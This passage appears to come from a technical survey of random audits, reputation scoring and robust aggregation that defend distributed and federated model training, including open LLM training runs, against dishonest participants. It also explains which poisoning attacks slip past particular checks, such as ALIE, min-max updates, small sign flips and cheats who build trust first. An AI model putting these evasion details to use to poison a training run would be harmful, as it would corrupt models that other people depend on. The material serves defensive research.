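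The audit probability *p*ₐ needs a positive minimum because reputations change only after audits. If *p*ₐ were zero and the cheats held most of the reputation, the master would accept their answer in every round and pay them. Rational workers in that group would learn to cheat every time, and no audit would correct the reputations.

Christoforou and colleagues prove that, with the minimum audit rate in place, the master can reach a state in which it always accepts the right answer and audits only at that rate. They assume that the master pays every rational worker at least the benefit the worker expects plus the cost of computing the task. Under that assumption, the result holds if at least one worker is not malicious, however many others are.

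The proof also places two conditions on the reputation formula. Repeated audits must raise the reputation of honest workers above that of persistent cheats by any desired factor within a bounded number of rounds. When one group has more reputation than another, an audit that finds everyone honest must not reverse their order. Of the four types, only Exponential meets both conditions. Under the Boinc type, one worker with a long streak outweighs eight workers with streaks of nine, who each have a reputation of 0. One more audit that finds everyone honest raises each of the eight to 0.9, and together they can outvote the first worker.

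The simulations used nine workers and a minimum audit probability of 0.01. When all nine were rational and began by cheating half the time, the audit probability *p*ₐ fell from 0.5 to the minimum in roughly 100 rounds with every reputation type, and slightly sooner without reputation. Payments alone were enough to make rational workers honest. Malicious workers do not respond to payments, and without reputation a malicious majority forced the master to audit every round. Reputation prevented this as long as at least one worker was not malicious. The time to reach the minimum grew with the number of malicious workers under Linear reputation, but not under Exponential.

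Exponential was also the only type that succeeded when the master paid just one of nine rational workers enough, but it was slow to respond to change. In another test, five of nine rational workers turned malicious at round 500, after the master had come to rely on them. The system recovered within a few hundred rounds. Recovery was faster with Linear than with Exponential because an Exponential reputation can never rise again after an early lie. At an audit probability of 0.01, the master waits 100 rounds on average for the first audit that can reveal such a change.

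Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016) had earlier studied a master that chooses the five most reputable workers from a larger pool, and found a direct trade-off between checking and errors, as they reported in *Internet Computing*. When workers were always available, the master accepted almost no wrong results with the Boinc type before *p*ₐ reached its minimum. It accepted more with Exponential, but Boinc required at least twice as many audits. Starting with *p*ₐ = 1 instead of 0.5 made the outcome less variable.

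A manager in federated learning cannot use the mechanism unchanged, because it relies on several workers computing the same task, which has one right answer. The workers' answers are compared by vote even when a round is not audited. Honest federated updates differ because they come from different data, so an unexamined update has no duplicate to check it against. The manager could still raise the examination probability when recent examinations reveal bad updates from senders it had trusted, and always keep that probability above a minimum.

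### What random checks cost and how much gets through

*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) applies random checks to model training. In its main setting, a manager has all the data and gives workers some of the data points each round. Each worker returns a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to better fit that worker's points. Up to *f* workers, fewer than half of the total, may send false gradients, and the manager does not know which workers they are.

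To detect every false gradient, the manager could give each point to *f* + 1 workers. At least one of them would be honest, so a false gradient would always cause a disagreement. The manager would then give the disputed points to *f* more workers and use the honest majority among the 2*f* + 1 copies to identify the dishonest workers. Gupta and Vaidya define efficiency as the number of gradients the manager uses divided by the number the workers compute. The efficiency of this scheme is 1/(*f* + 1) even if everyone is honest, or 25% when *f* is 3.

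Their randomised scheme normally gives each point to one worker. Before changing the model, the manager decides with probability *q* to check the round by the procedure just described, and it permanently removes any worker it catches. An unchecked round has an efficiency of 1, and a checked one has an efficiency of at least 1/(2*f* + 1). The expected efficiency is therefore at least

(1 − *q*) + *q*/(2*f* + 1) = 1 − *q* · 2*f*/(2*f* + 1)

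A faulty update gets through when at least one cheat tampers with its gradient and the manager does not check. If each of the *f* cheats tampers independently with probability *p* in every round, the chance of this is

(1 − (1 − *p*)ᶠ) · (1 − *q*)

This holds until the manager catches the first cheat, after which *f* falls. The manager catches a given cheat in any round with probability *qp*, since the cheat must tamper and the manager must check. The chance that the cheat goes uncaught for *t* rounds is (1 − *qp*)ᵗ, or less if it tampers with probability greater than *p*.

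Suppose there are three cheats (*f* = 3), the manager checks each round with probability *q* = 0.1, and each cheat tampers with probability *p* = 0.2. The expected efficiency is then at least 0.914. The chance that at least one cheat tampers in a round is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, and the manager skips the check 90% of the time, so early in training about 44% of updates are faulty. That share falls only as the manager removes the cheats. Each cheat survives a round with probability 0.98, so its half-life is about 34 rounds and it has a 13% chance of lasting 100.

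The number of bad updates that a cheat lands does not depend on how often it tampers. Consider only the rounds in which it tampers. The manager checks each of these with probability *q*, so the chance that exactly *k* bad updates get through before the first check is (1 − *q*)ᵏ · *q*. The average of this distribution is

(1 − *q*)/*q*

When *q* is 0.1, a cheat gets nine bad updates accepted on average before the manager catches it. The manager catches it after about 10 rounds if it tampers in every round, or about 500 if it tampers in one round out of 50, but the average is nine bad updates either way. About one cheat in ten gets 22 or more accepted. These figures assume that training lasts long enough for the manager to catch the cheat, and that the cheat cannot come back under a new identity.

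The table shows how the results vary with *q* for three cheats that each tamper with probability 0.2. The fourth column gives the average number of gradients that workers compute for each gradient the manager uses, when the checks find no fault.

| Check probability *q* | Expected efficiency, at least | Chance of a faulty update at the start | Gradients computed per gradient used | Half-life of a cheat | Bad updates per cheat |
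|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 346 rounds | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.914 | 0.44 | 1.3 | 34 rounds | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 7 rounds | 1 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0 | 4 | 3 rounds | 0 |

The fourth column shows that checks add more computation than expected efficiency implies. Expected efficiency averages the efficiency of individual rounds, but a checked round uses several times as much computation as an unchecked one. An efficiency of 0.914 therefore doesn't mean that checks take only about 9% of the computation. With *f* = 3, a check that finds nothing requires three extra copies of every gradient, so checking a tenth of the rounds adds 30% to the total computation. If every check needed all seven copies, the increase would be 60%.

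Gupta and Vaidya mention an alternative that takes less computation, in which the manager recomputes the gradients itself. Its own result is trustworthy, so a check requires computing each gradient only one extra time, and checking a tenth of the rounds adds 10% to the gradient computation. However, the manager does all the extra work.

A manager who checks updates at random can accept some faulty ones because gradient training converges from any starting point. A bad update moves the model to a new starting point, and later rounds repair the damage. A sender that stops tampering therefore does no lasting harm, and if it continues, the manager will eventually check one of its bad updates. This argument applies to the long run, but a real manager stops training at some point, and a bad update in one of the last rounds leaves little time for repair.

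### Choosing how often and whom to check

No value of *q* gives both the highest efficiency and the fewest faulty updates, so Gupta and Vaidya propose adjusting it as training proceeds. In each round the manager chooses the *q* that minimises

(1 − λ) · (1 − expected efficiency)² + λ · (chance of a faulty update)²

The weight λ is 1 − exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the model's current average loss. When the loss is high, λ is close to 1 and preventing faulty updates matters more. When the loss is low, saving computation matters more. Writing *A* for 2*f*/(2*f* + 1) and *B* for 1 − (1 − *p*)ᶠ, and setting the derivative to zero, gives

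*q* = (exp(ℓ) − 1) · *B*² / (*A*² + (exp(ℓ) − 1) · *B*²)

With three cheats and *p* = 0.2, the manager checks 74% of rounds when the loss is 2.3, about the loss of a ten-class classifier that guesses at random. It checks 36% when the loss is 1 and 3% when the loss is 0.1. As the manager removes cheats, *f* and *q* fall, and *q* reaches zero when no cheats remain.

The rule needs *p*, which the manager cannot observe directly, and *f*, for which it may know only an upper limit. It also needs the loss. The manager can ask the workers to measure this, but some of them may lie, so Gupta and Vaidya suggest leaving out the extreme reports before averaging. The loss is also a poor indicator of targeted poisoning, which may hardly affect it. The rule also makes checks rarest near the end of training, when there is the least time for later training to correct a bad update.

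Gupta and Vaidya also advise the manager to check outlier gradients with higher probability, and to give workers reliability scores and check those with low scores more often. They give no formula for varying the checks and report no experiments, but the average of (1 − *q*)/*q* bad updates per cheating worker gives a rough idea of when varying them helps.

Suppose a manager has 100 workers and can make ten individual checks per round. If it checks everyone with probability 0.1, each cheat gets nine bad updates accepted on average before being caught. Now suppose it checks 90 trusted workers with probability 0.05 and the other ten with probability 0.55, which also comes to ten checks per round. A distrusted cheat now gets only about 0.8 bad updates accepted, but a trusted one gets 19. The change reduces the total number of bad updates accepted only if more than about 55% of the cheats are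 in the distrusted group, which contains 10% of the workers. Checking trusted workers half as often therefore helps only if reputation is quite informative, and a cheat gains a good deal by earning trust first.

### Random validators in model training

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use random recomputation in a system with no central manager, where participants train one model together on public data. A public random seed determines which examples each participant uses in a given step, so anyone can repeat anyone else's computation. Participants also publish cryptographic fingerprints of their gradients, so they can't change the gradients later.

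After the step, the participants jointly make a random draw that none of them can control to select a few validators and the participants they will check. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient from the seed and compares the result with the published fingerprint. If the two differ, the validator accuses the target, and the other participants repeat the computation to check the accusation. They then ban the target or, if the accusation was false, the validator. An attacker cannot behave well only when it will be checked, because the draw takes place after it has committed to its gradient.

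As well as checking each other at random, the participants combine their gradients with a robust average that limits the influence of any gradient far from the centre, so an attacker can do less harm before the others ban it. In experiments with an image classifier and a language model, seven of the 16 participants were attackers. Some of the attacks set training back, but the models recovered after the honest participants exposed and banned the attackers.

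The robust average matters because an attacker can send many bad gradients before the others ban it. For a rough estimate, suppose one of the 16 participants acts as a validator in each step and checks one other, which uses about 6% of the group's computing power. If dishonest validators never report anyone, only an honest validator can expose the attacker, and the probability that one checks it in a given step is 9/16 · 1/15, or about 0.04. The attacker could therefore expect to send about 26 bad gradients before being banned. With a plain average, each of these could alter the model by any amount.

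In federated learning, by contrast, only the sender has the data behind an update. *FedBlock* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also selects updates at random, but tests them instead of recomputing them. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, replaces the manager. In each round it lists the participants whose updates need examination, choosing them uniformly at random by default. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the contract could instead favour participants with low trust scores or few past examinations, which would be closer to Gupta and Vaidya's advice.

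In the experiments, 30 participants were on the list in each round, which was 15% of the 200 participants in the tests on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% of the 3,383 in the tests on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Fifteen verifiers each examined seven participants chosen at random from the list, so a participant on the list was examined 3.5 times on average and had about a 2% chance of not being examined at all.

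The verifiers look only at changes to the model's last layer. They apply two filters, based on the observation that attackers with the same goal tend to produce similar changes. An update scores 0 if both filters flag it, ½ if only one does, and 1 if neither does. A participant's trust score is the average of all its scores so far, or 1 if it has none. The contract weights each update by its sender's trust score and amount of data. Unexamined updates still enter the model, but those from senders with poor records get less weight.

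With a quarter of the participants attacking, the verifiers identified all the attackers in each of the six combinations of data set and attack. The attackers' chosen error occurred in 1.0% to 3.6% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 6% to 8% on EMNIST. Accuracy on the main task was about 84% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on EMNIST. FedGrad, a similar defence in which a central server tests all the participants selected for the round, gave comparable protection but took at least three times as long per round. Much of FedBlock's speed advantage came from verifiers working in parallel, and the two systems also use different tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking at random.

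FedBlock also misclassified many honest participants. It correctly identified only 74% to 81% of them on CIFAR-10 and 83% to 84% on EMNIST. Some of these errors follow from the design, because one filter flags every participant whose score is above the median, which is about half of those tested even when there are no attackers. Weighting by trust reduces the effect of such errors, since an honest participant with a few low scores loses influence but is not removed.

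Dishonest verifiers were a more serious problem. On CIFAR-10, the attackers' chosen error succeeded in 1% of cases when all verifiers were honest, 58% when 10% of them reversed their scores, and 77% when 30% did. Accuracy on the main task stayed near 84% throughout, so it did not reveal the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues then accepted only participants with trust scores above ½ as verifiers, the attackers' success rate fell to 0.5%.

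### Random checks when the data are private

The average of nine bad updates per cheat holds only if every check gives the right result. Checkers can achieve this by recomputing results exactly in Gupta and Vaidya's main setting, in volunteer computing and in the system of Gorbunov and colleagues. But to do so they need the data, which participants in federated learning keep private.

Recomputation does not expose corrupted data. Gupta and Vaidya note that when workers use their own data, the manager must therefore validate it too. They say most tools for this require a lot of computation, and suggest using random checks to limit that computation as well.

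Without access to the data, the manager has to use a test that sometimes errs. If the test has miss rate μ, the manager detects a given bad update with probability *q*(1 − μ) instead of *q*, and the average number of bad updates per cheat becomes

(1 − *q*(1 − μ)) / (*q*(1 − μ))

At PoCQ's average miss rate of 61%, a manager that checks a tenth of the updates would accept about 25 bad ones from each cheat before catching it, compared with nine if the test never missed. If an attack always passes the test, as LIE did against PoCQ, the manager never catches the cheat, however often it checks.

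False alarms make permanent exclusion risky. If the false-alarm rate is φ, a manager that excludes participants after one bad verdict removes an honest participant after 1/(*q*φ) rounds on average. At *q* = 0.1, that is 200 rounds for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 38 rounds for 26%, which is about the rate at which FedBlock suspected honest participants in several of its CIFAR-10 tests. A manager could require several bad verdicts before excluding anyone, but a cheat that mixes bad updates with good ones would then get more bad updates accepted before the manager removed it.

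## Testing every update cheaply and a few in depth

A manager that checks a tenth of the updates at random accepts an average of nine bad ones from each cheater before catching it. If the check needs little computation, the manager can run it on every update. It can also combine the updates by a rule that limits the influence of each one, so that a bad update does little harm even if it passes. Neither method reliably stops attackers who keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones. Some systems that train language models over the internet therefore also run a slower, more revealing test on a few participants per round.

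### Combining updates by their median

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far outliers can move the result. One such rule is the coordinate-wise median. For each parameter, the manager sorts the values that the participants sent and takes the middle one. In the example below, four honest participants and one attacker send updates to a model with two parameters.

| Update | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
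|---|---|---|
| Honest participant A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Honest participant B | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Honest participant C | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Honest participant D | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attacker | −20 | 30 |
| Average of all five | −3.16 | 6.4 |
| Median of all five | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The average moves the first parameter in the wrong direction and the second much too far. The median stays close to the honest averages of 1.05 and 0.5, and it would have been the same if the attacker had sent −20 million. As long as attackers are in the minority, the median of each parameter cannot leave the range of the honest values.

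The manager needs no history, held-out data or threshold to take the median of each parameter. Finding the median of *m* values takes time roughly proportional to *m*, so the total work grows with the number of participants times the number of parameters. For ten updates to a model with 11.2 million parameters, the manager reads 112 million numbers. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, compares all 45 pairs of updates, or 504 million pairs of numbers. With 100 updates, the median takes about ten times as much work and Krum 110 times as much. The manager must hold all the values for a parameter at once to find their median, but it can add up an average as the updates arrive.

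Colluding attackers can still shift the median without sending an unusual value. Suppose seven honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 for a parameter, which gives a median of 1.1. If three attackers all send 0.8, the median of the ten values falls to 0.95. The attackers sent the same value as one of the honest participants, and they can repeat the shift in every round.

Taking the median also suppresses honest minorities' updates. If one of five hospitals treats a rare disease and its update moves a parameter by 2, while the other four leave it unchanged, the average change is 0.4 and the median change is 0. The hospital's update then has no effect on that parameter, even though the manager has not rejected it.

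*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that robust aggregation can fail against a simple attack. The attackers send the average honest update with its sign reversed, multiplied by a factor λ. If they control 20% of the participants, a λ of 4 exactly cancels the honest updates in a plain average. With a suitable λ, the attack also greatly reduced accuracy under robust aggregation.

However, an attacker who tries to avoid notice may be limited to a weak attack. Zheng and colleagues also tried the min-max attack, which makes the largest change that keeps the bad update no further from any honest update than the honest updates are from each other. When participants trained for five passes over their data before sending an update, this attack did little harm even without a defence. On one data set, its effective λ stayed between −1 and 2, but the attack needed a λ above 2 to work.

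### Reputation as a weight

A manager that tests everything can still use reputation, to decide how much each update counts. In the system that Younesi, Kiss and colleagues presented in *FLARE* (2025), the server scores every update it receives in three ways:

- Consistency measures whether the update points in the same direction as the sender's earlier ones.
- The anomaly score falls when the update is far from the round's average, after allowing for how much each parameter normally varies.
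- The temporal score rewards regular participation and steady response times.

The reputation *R* is a weighted sum of the three scores, and the server shifts the weights towards whichever scores currently best distinguish suspicious senders. It compares *R* with a threshold Θ, which starts at 0.5. The server leaves out updates from senders whose *R* is below Θ/2 and weights every other update in proportion to *R* times the sender's amount of data. It also shortens any update longer than the median length.

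Suppose ten participants have equal amounts of data, and eight are honest with a reputation of 0.9 while two are attackers with 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the attackers are still included because their scores are above 0.25, but their share of the combined update falls from 20% to 0.6/7.8, or about 8%. An honest hospital with unusual data and the same score of 0.3 would have a third of a trusted participant's influence, whereas a rule that only accepts or rejects would give it full influence or none.

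The threshold rises as the model converges and falls when many updates look suspicious. With the published settings, it drops by 0.15 if 30% of a round's updates look suspicious, so a large attack makes the rule more lenient. Younesi and colleagues lower the threshold to avoid removing too many participants during an attack.

Participants start with a reputation of 0.5, gain 0.05 after a round of good behaviour and lose 0.15 after a suspicious one. In the pseudocode, however, the server recomputes each selected participant's reputation from the three scores before it weights the update. The gains and losses therefore mainly affect who is selected, and earlier rounds affect the weight only through the three scores.

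Younesi and colleagues tested the system with 100 participants, selecting ten in each of 200 rounds. They used three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. When attackers sent random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.2% with 5% attackers to 85.1% with 30%. Replacing the gradual weights with an accept-or-reject decision lowered accuracy in the 30% case to 76.7%. This supports the use of weights, but accuracy also fell when the researchers removed the random noise that participants add to their updates for privacy. That is odd because this noise would normally be expected to reduce accuracy.

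The table shows how well the system identified the attackers, as an F1 score where 1 is perfect, and the model's final loss on CIFAR-10. In the alternating attack, attackers behave honestly 70% of the time. Statistical mimicry mixes an honest update with a synthetic one and a small, constant drift. ALIE is the same attack as LIE, which PoCQ missed every time.

| Attack | F1, MNIST | F1, SVHN | F1, CIFAR-10 | Loss, CIFAR-10 |
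|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.929 | 0.891 | 0.790 | 1.491 |
| Random noise | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.784 | 1.499 |
| Scaled updates | 0.928 | 0.886 | 0.771 | 1.502 |
| Alternating | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.787 | 1.500 |
| Statistical mimicry | 0.826 | 0.511 | 0.710 | 1.596 |
| ALIE | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 | 3.847 |

The system handled the first four attacks well, but ALIE defeated it on the two harder data sets. On CIFAR-10 the model ended up worse than random guessing, which gives a loss of about 2.3. Younesi and colleagues describe their system as the strongest against ALIE, but they compare its detection scores with those of rival methods only on MNIST. The accuracy figures they list for ALIE and mimicry are almost identical to the F1 scores, which may be a mistake, so the loss is the more reliable measure.

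Scoring takes very little time. Over the 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, aggregation took 36 to 40 seconds in total, or about 0.2 seconds per round for ten updates to a model with 11.2 million parameters. Even if scoring accounted for all of this time, skipping one update in ten would save about 0.02 seconds per round.

### Randomly chosen reviewers

FedReview examines every update more thoroughly and gives the work to participants. It works as follows:

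1. The server collects updates from one random group of participants and draws reviewers at random from the rest, so nobody reviews their own update.
2. Each reviewer applies every update to the current model and measures the loss on its own training data. If its data are uneven, it uses a sample with equal numbers from each class.
3. The reviewer ranks the updates by loss and counts those that look bad.
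4. The server takes the median of these counts as the number of updates to remove, and a majority vote over the rankings decides which ones.

A reviewer counts an update as bad if its loss exceeds the median loss by more than *k* times the spread, where *k* is normally 1. The spread is the square root of the median squared distance from the median loss. Suppose eight updates have losses of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.55, 0.57, 0.58, 1.40 and 1.60. The median is 0.56 and the spread is about 0.03, so the limit is about 0.59 and the reviewer counts the last two updates as bad.

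If the losses are symmetrical, this limit with *k* = 1 would make the reviewers count about a quarter of the updates as bad even if everyone were honest. By definition, half of all losses are further from the median than the spread, and half of those would be on the high side. A higher *k* would accept more good updates but also more bad ones.

Zheng and colleagues report up to 30% better accuracy than with three robust aggregation rules, including the coordinate-wise median. The attackers in their study only tried to make the model less accurate, and a targeted attack may hardly affect the loss that reviewers measure.

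The server needs no validation data and keeps no record of the participants, so they can leave and return under new identities without disrupting the method. But the reviewers do a lot of work. If five reviewers each examine ten updates, together they perform 50 evaluations on their full training sets and download 50 updates. They also see other participants' updates, which weakens privacy.

FedBlock (also 2024) and PoCQ (2026) delegate examination too, but each examiner runs a much lighter check. Open training projects for language models still measure the loss, but they pay dedicated validators to do it for only a few participants per round.

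### Fast checks for many, loss measurements for a few

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that lets anyone help train a language model and pays participants in cryptocurrency for useful updates. The training data are public, unlike in federated learning, so a validator can test an update on the kind of data that produced it. Several validators can take part, each with money at stake. The one with the largest stake acts as the manager and publishes the list of participants whose updates everyone should combine.

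In each round, a validator runs fast checks on a large group of participants. It checks that each participant's update arrived within a short time window and has the right format. It also compares two parameters from each block of the participant's model parameters with its own copy. If they differ by more than three training steps on average, the participant is out of sync with the others and fails.

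For a much smaller group of participants, the validator also measures the loss on a random sample of data before and after applying each participant's update. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.996, for example, the update scores 0.004. The validator takes a smaller step than it would in training because large steps made the scores noisier.

A participant's score can change a lot from one round to the next, so the validator ranks the measured participants against each other and passes the ranking to OpenSkill, a rating system developed for games with many players. Each participant's rating carries over between rounds and changes when the validator measures that participant again.

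A high rating is not enough, because participants can see each other's updates and copy them. The validator assigns each participant its own portion of the data for the round. It then checks whether the update improves the loss more on that portion than on random data. The result feeds a running average μ, which stays above zero for participants who train on their own portion and near zero for those who do not. Each failed fast check multiplies μ by 0.75, so after three failures in a row it has fallen to 42% of its earlier value. The participant's final score is

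score = μ · rating

The validators combine the updates of the 15 participants with the highest scores, giving each the same weight, and leave out all the others.

The validator chooses participants for loss measurement at random, and the published procedure does not weight the choice by rating, so reputation affects only whether an update is used. In the main training run, the validators measured five participants per round and combined 15 updates. At least ten of those updates therefore entered the model based on their senders' earlier results, without a loss measurement in that round. The top 15 participants always went through the fast checks, so one that dropped out or fell behind could lose its place quickly.

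Gauntlet in effect accepts updates from participants near the top by default and checks them at random. If 25 participants are active and the validator measures five per round, each has a 20% chance of being measured. If a top participant starts sending bad updates that pass the fast checks, four of them would be combined, on average, before the participant is next measured. One bad result might not remove it from the top 15, because its rating also reflects earlier rounds. Gauntlet discards updates from participants outside the top 15 by default, but it can still measure those updates and raise the participants' ratings.

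Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad update can be accepted before the sender's score falls, and that an extremely large one could wreck the model. To limit this risk, they rescale all updates to the same length before combining them, so a sender gains nothing by making an update a thousand times larger. They then keep only the sign of each combined value, so every parameter moves up or down by the same fixed step.

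### What the two training runs showed

The first Gauntlet run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. At five loss measurements and 15 combined updates per round, that comes to about 100,000 measurements for 300,000 combined updates. The model performed about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, both scored 51.0%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the Gauntlet model scored 71.4% and the conventional one 71.9%. The Gauntlet run may have used more data than the conventional one, because participants could process more than the standard amount.

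Lidin and colleagues did not count how many people took part or how many misbehaved. In a separate simulation, they compared a participant with the standard amount of data, one with twice as much, and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The participants' ratings quickly diverged, but none of the three was trying to poison the model.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Each participant needed at least eight high-end graphics processors and trained for 20 minutes per round. The validator ran fast checks on every participant and measured the loss for only some of them, on small samples of data. This time it rescaled the updates relative to their median length.

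| | 1.2-billion-parameter run | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants over the whole run | not reported | at least 70 |
| Active participants per round | not reported | 24.4 on average |
| Updates combined per round | 15 | 16.9 on average, at most 20 |
| Participants given fast checks | a large group, always including the top 15 | all |
| Participants with loss measured per round | 5 | a subset of unreported size |

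Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. LLaMA-2-70B had nearly twice as much training data, and the two runs used different text, so the comparison shows only that open participation did not prevent a competitive result.

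Lidin and colleagues say the system filtered out updates that looked poor or dishonest, including suspected copies, but they do not give numbers for each kind. On average, 7.5 active participants per round did not have their updates combined. At least 4.4 of them would have been left out even if everyone had been honest, because there were only 20 places. About three places per round still stayed empty on average, because either too few participants were active or too few passed the checks.

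The 7.5 participants left out of each round had eight processors each, and together they spent at least 20 processor-hours on updates that never entered the model. The organisers wanted some surplus participants so that a replacement was ready whenever someone dropped out.

Both runs show that the design can work with strangers who are paid for good updates. They give much less evidence about deliberate poisoning, because neither included planted attackers or a comparison run without the checks. Someone who wanted to damage the model and did not care about being paid would be a harder test.

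### The price of doing everything twice

When data are public, the most thorough examination is to have someone else repeat the work. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) compare this with applying a test that takes little computation to everything. They study pipeline-parallel training, in which each worker holds only a few layers of the model and passes its intermediate results to the next worker. They examine these intermediate results, not whole updates.

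In a scheme proposed in 2024, half the workers repeat the computation of the other half. The scheme finds every attacker but halves the speed of training. Dolatabadi and colleagues report a training speed of 6,483 tokens per second for the scheme, against 12,966 for their own method. The first number is exactly half the second, so they probably calculated it instead of running the scheme.

In SENTINEL, trusted verifiers placed between the workers keep a running average of the results at each stage. They compare every new result with this average on four measures, including the share of values whose sign has changed. They ban a worker after five violations of the limits, or immediately for an extreme deviation. The verifiers do not repeat any training, so they can run on ordinary processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs $0.154 per hour to rent, compared with $1.212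 for a worker. At those prices, the 32 verifiers in one of their experiments would add about 3% to the cost of its 128 workers.

The low-compute test was less accurate than duplication but usually good enough. On one data set, with a mixture of attacks, it found 87% of the attackers, and 92% of the workers it flagged were attackers. The model's final loss was 3.784, compared with 3.778 in training without attackers.

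Some attacks escaped detection completely. When attackers randomly reversed the sign of 1% of the values in the gradients they passed back, the verifiers caught none of them, and the loss rose from 3.82 to 3.99. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by about 19%. That is a substantial increase, although Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little damage. Their claim is true compared with the worst attacks, some of which raised the loss above 10 when there was no verification.

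They also reject random checks, because some attacks can ruin training within a few steps. This conflicts with Gupta and Vaidya's argument that later rounds repair the damage from an occasional bad update, partly because the systems combine work differently. In a pipeline, a false result goes directly into the next worker's computation and can corrupt everything after it. In federated learning, a bad update is first combined with many others, and the manager can limit its influence by using a median or rescaling. Random checks are much safer when the system has such a limit.

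### When skipping examinations is worth it

Whether random screening saves enough to matter depends on how the cost of an examination compares with the cost of training the update. Let *r* be the ratio of the two. If the manager examines each update with probability *q*, the share of all computation that goes into training is

1/(1 + *qr*)

The table applies this to full duplication and to two of the systems that Abed and colleagues timed. It uses each validator's checking time as the examination time per participant.

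| Examination | Cost relative to training, *r* | Training share if every update is examined | Training share if a tenth are examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ's geometric check | 3.5% | 97% | 99.7% |
| VBFL's retraining and evaluation | 42.5% | 70% | 96% |
| Full duplication | 100% | 50% | 91% |

With the geometric check, examining only a tenth of the updates saves about 3% of the computation, but the manager then accepts at least nine bad updates from each cheat on average, which is a poor trade. With full duplication, random checks save about 41% of the computation and may be the only practical way to use such a thorough test.

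The manager can run the geometric check on every update and also duplicate a tenth of them, which leaves 88% of the computation for training. The geometric check stops crude attacks immediately, and duplication eventually catches attackers who have learned to pass it. Duplication only works where the training data are public, so a manager in federated learning would have to use a loss measurement for the second test.

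The ratio *r* can be misleading if one party has to do all the examinations. In Covenant-72B, each participant trained on 5,760 text sequences per round. Training on a sequence takes about three times as much computation as measuring its loss, so if the validator used 400 sequences to measure one participant's loss, this would take only 2.3% as much computation as that participant's training. But measuring all 24 active participants would take more than half as much computation as one participant's training for the round, and the validator would need enough hardware to handle it. Sampling a few participants keeps the validator's load small, even though measuring everyone would add little to the run's total computation.

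By the same calculation, the rule that Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues proposed in 2021 saves very little computation. If their distance test took as much computation as PoCQ's geometric check, skipping the 5.7% of updates discarded in their simulation would save only 0.2% of the computation used for training. The rule would save more with a test that takes nearly as much computation as training, or with a manager whose capacity is very limited.

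## When to accept, examine or discard an update

Whether to examine an update depends on how much work the test takes, how likely the update is to be bad and how much harm a bad update would do. Combining these quantities in one calculation explains why some designers examine reputable senders most and others examine them least.

### What each choice is worth

Let *b* be the chance that an update is bad, judging by its sender's record (*b* no longer stands for batch size). *V* is the value of a good update to the model, *H* the harm done by a bad one and *c* the cost of an examination. As before, μ is the test's miss rate and φ its false-alarm rate.

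| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Discard unseen | 0 |
| Accept unseen | (1 − *b*)*V* − *bH* |
| Examine, and accept if it passes | (1 − *b*)(1 − φ)*V* − *b*μ*H* − *c* |

Without a test, the manager should accept an update if *b* is below *V*/(*V* + *H*) and discard it otherwise. A test adds a third option. Examining is better than accepting unseen if the harm it prevents, *b*(1 − μ)*H*, exceeds the good updates it wrongly rejects, (1 − *b*)φ*V*, plus its cost *c*. Solving for *b* gives the lower threshold:

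*b* > (*c* + φ*V*) / ((1 − μ)*H* + φ*V*)

Examining is better than discarding unseen if its expected value is above zero, which gives the upper threshold:

*b* < ((1 − φ)*V* − *c*) / ((1 − φ)*V* + μ*H*)

Suppose *V* = 1, *H* = 20, *c* = 0.1, μ = 0.1 and φ = 0.05. One bad update then does as much harm as losing 20 good ones, and an examination takes resources worth a tenth of a good update. The manager should accept an update unseen if the probability that it is bad is below 0.15/18.05, or about 0.8%, and discard it unseen if that probability is above 0.85/2.95, or about 29%. It should examine updates between the two thresholds. Without the test, it would accept every update below 1/21, or about 4.8%, and discard the rest.

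There is a range in which examining pays only if

*c* < (1 − μ − φ) · *VH*/(*V* + *H*)

With these numbers, an examination that uses resources worth more than 0.81 of a good update is never worthwhile, whoever the sender is.

### Why the two sides disagree

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or run a test first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single treatment threshold with two for cases where an imperfect test is available. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* attributes this to the cost of a test, which makes testing sensible only if the result can change the decision. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that treatment would still be the better choice after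 a negative result.

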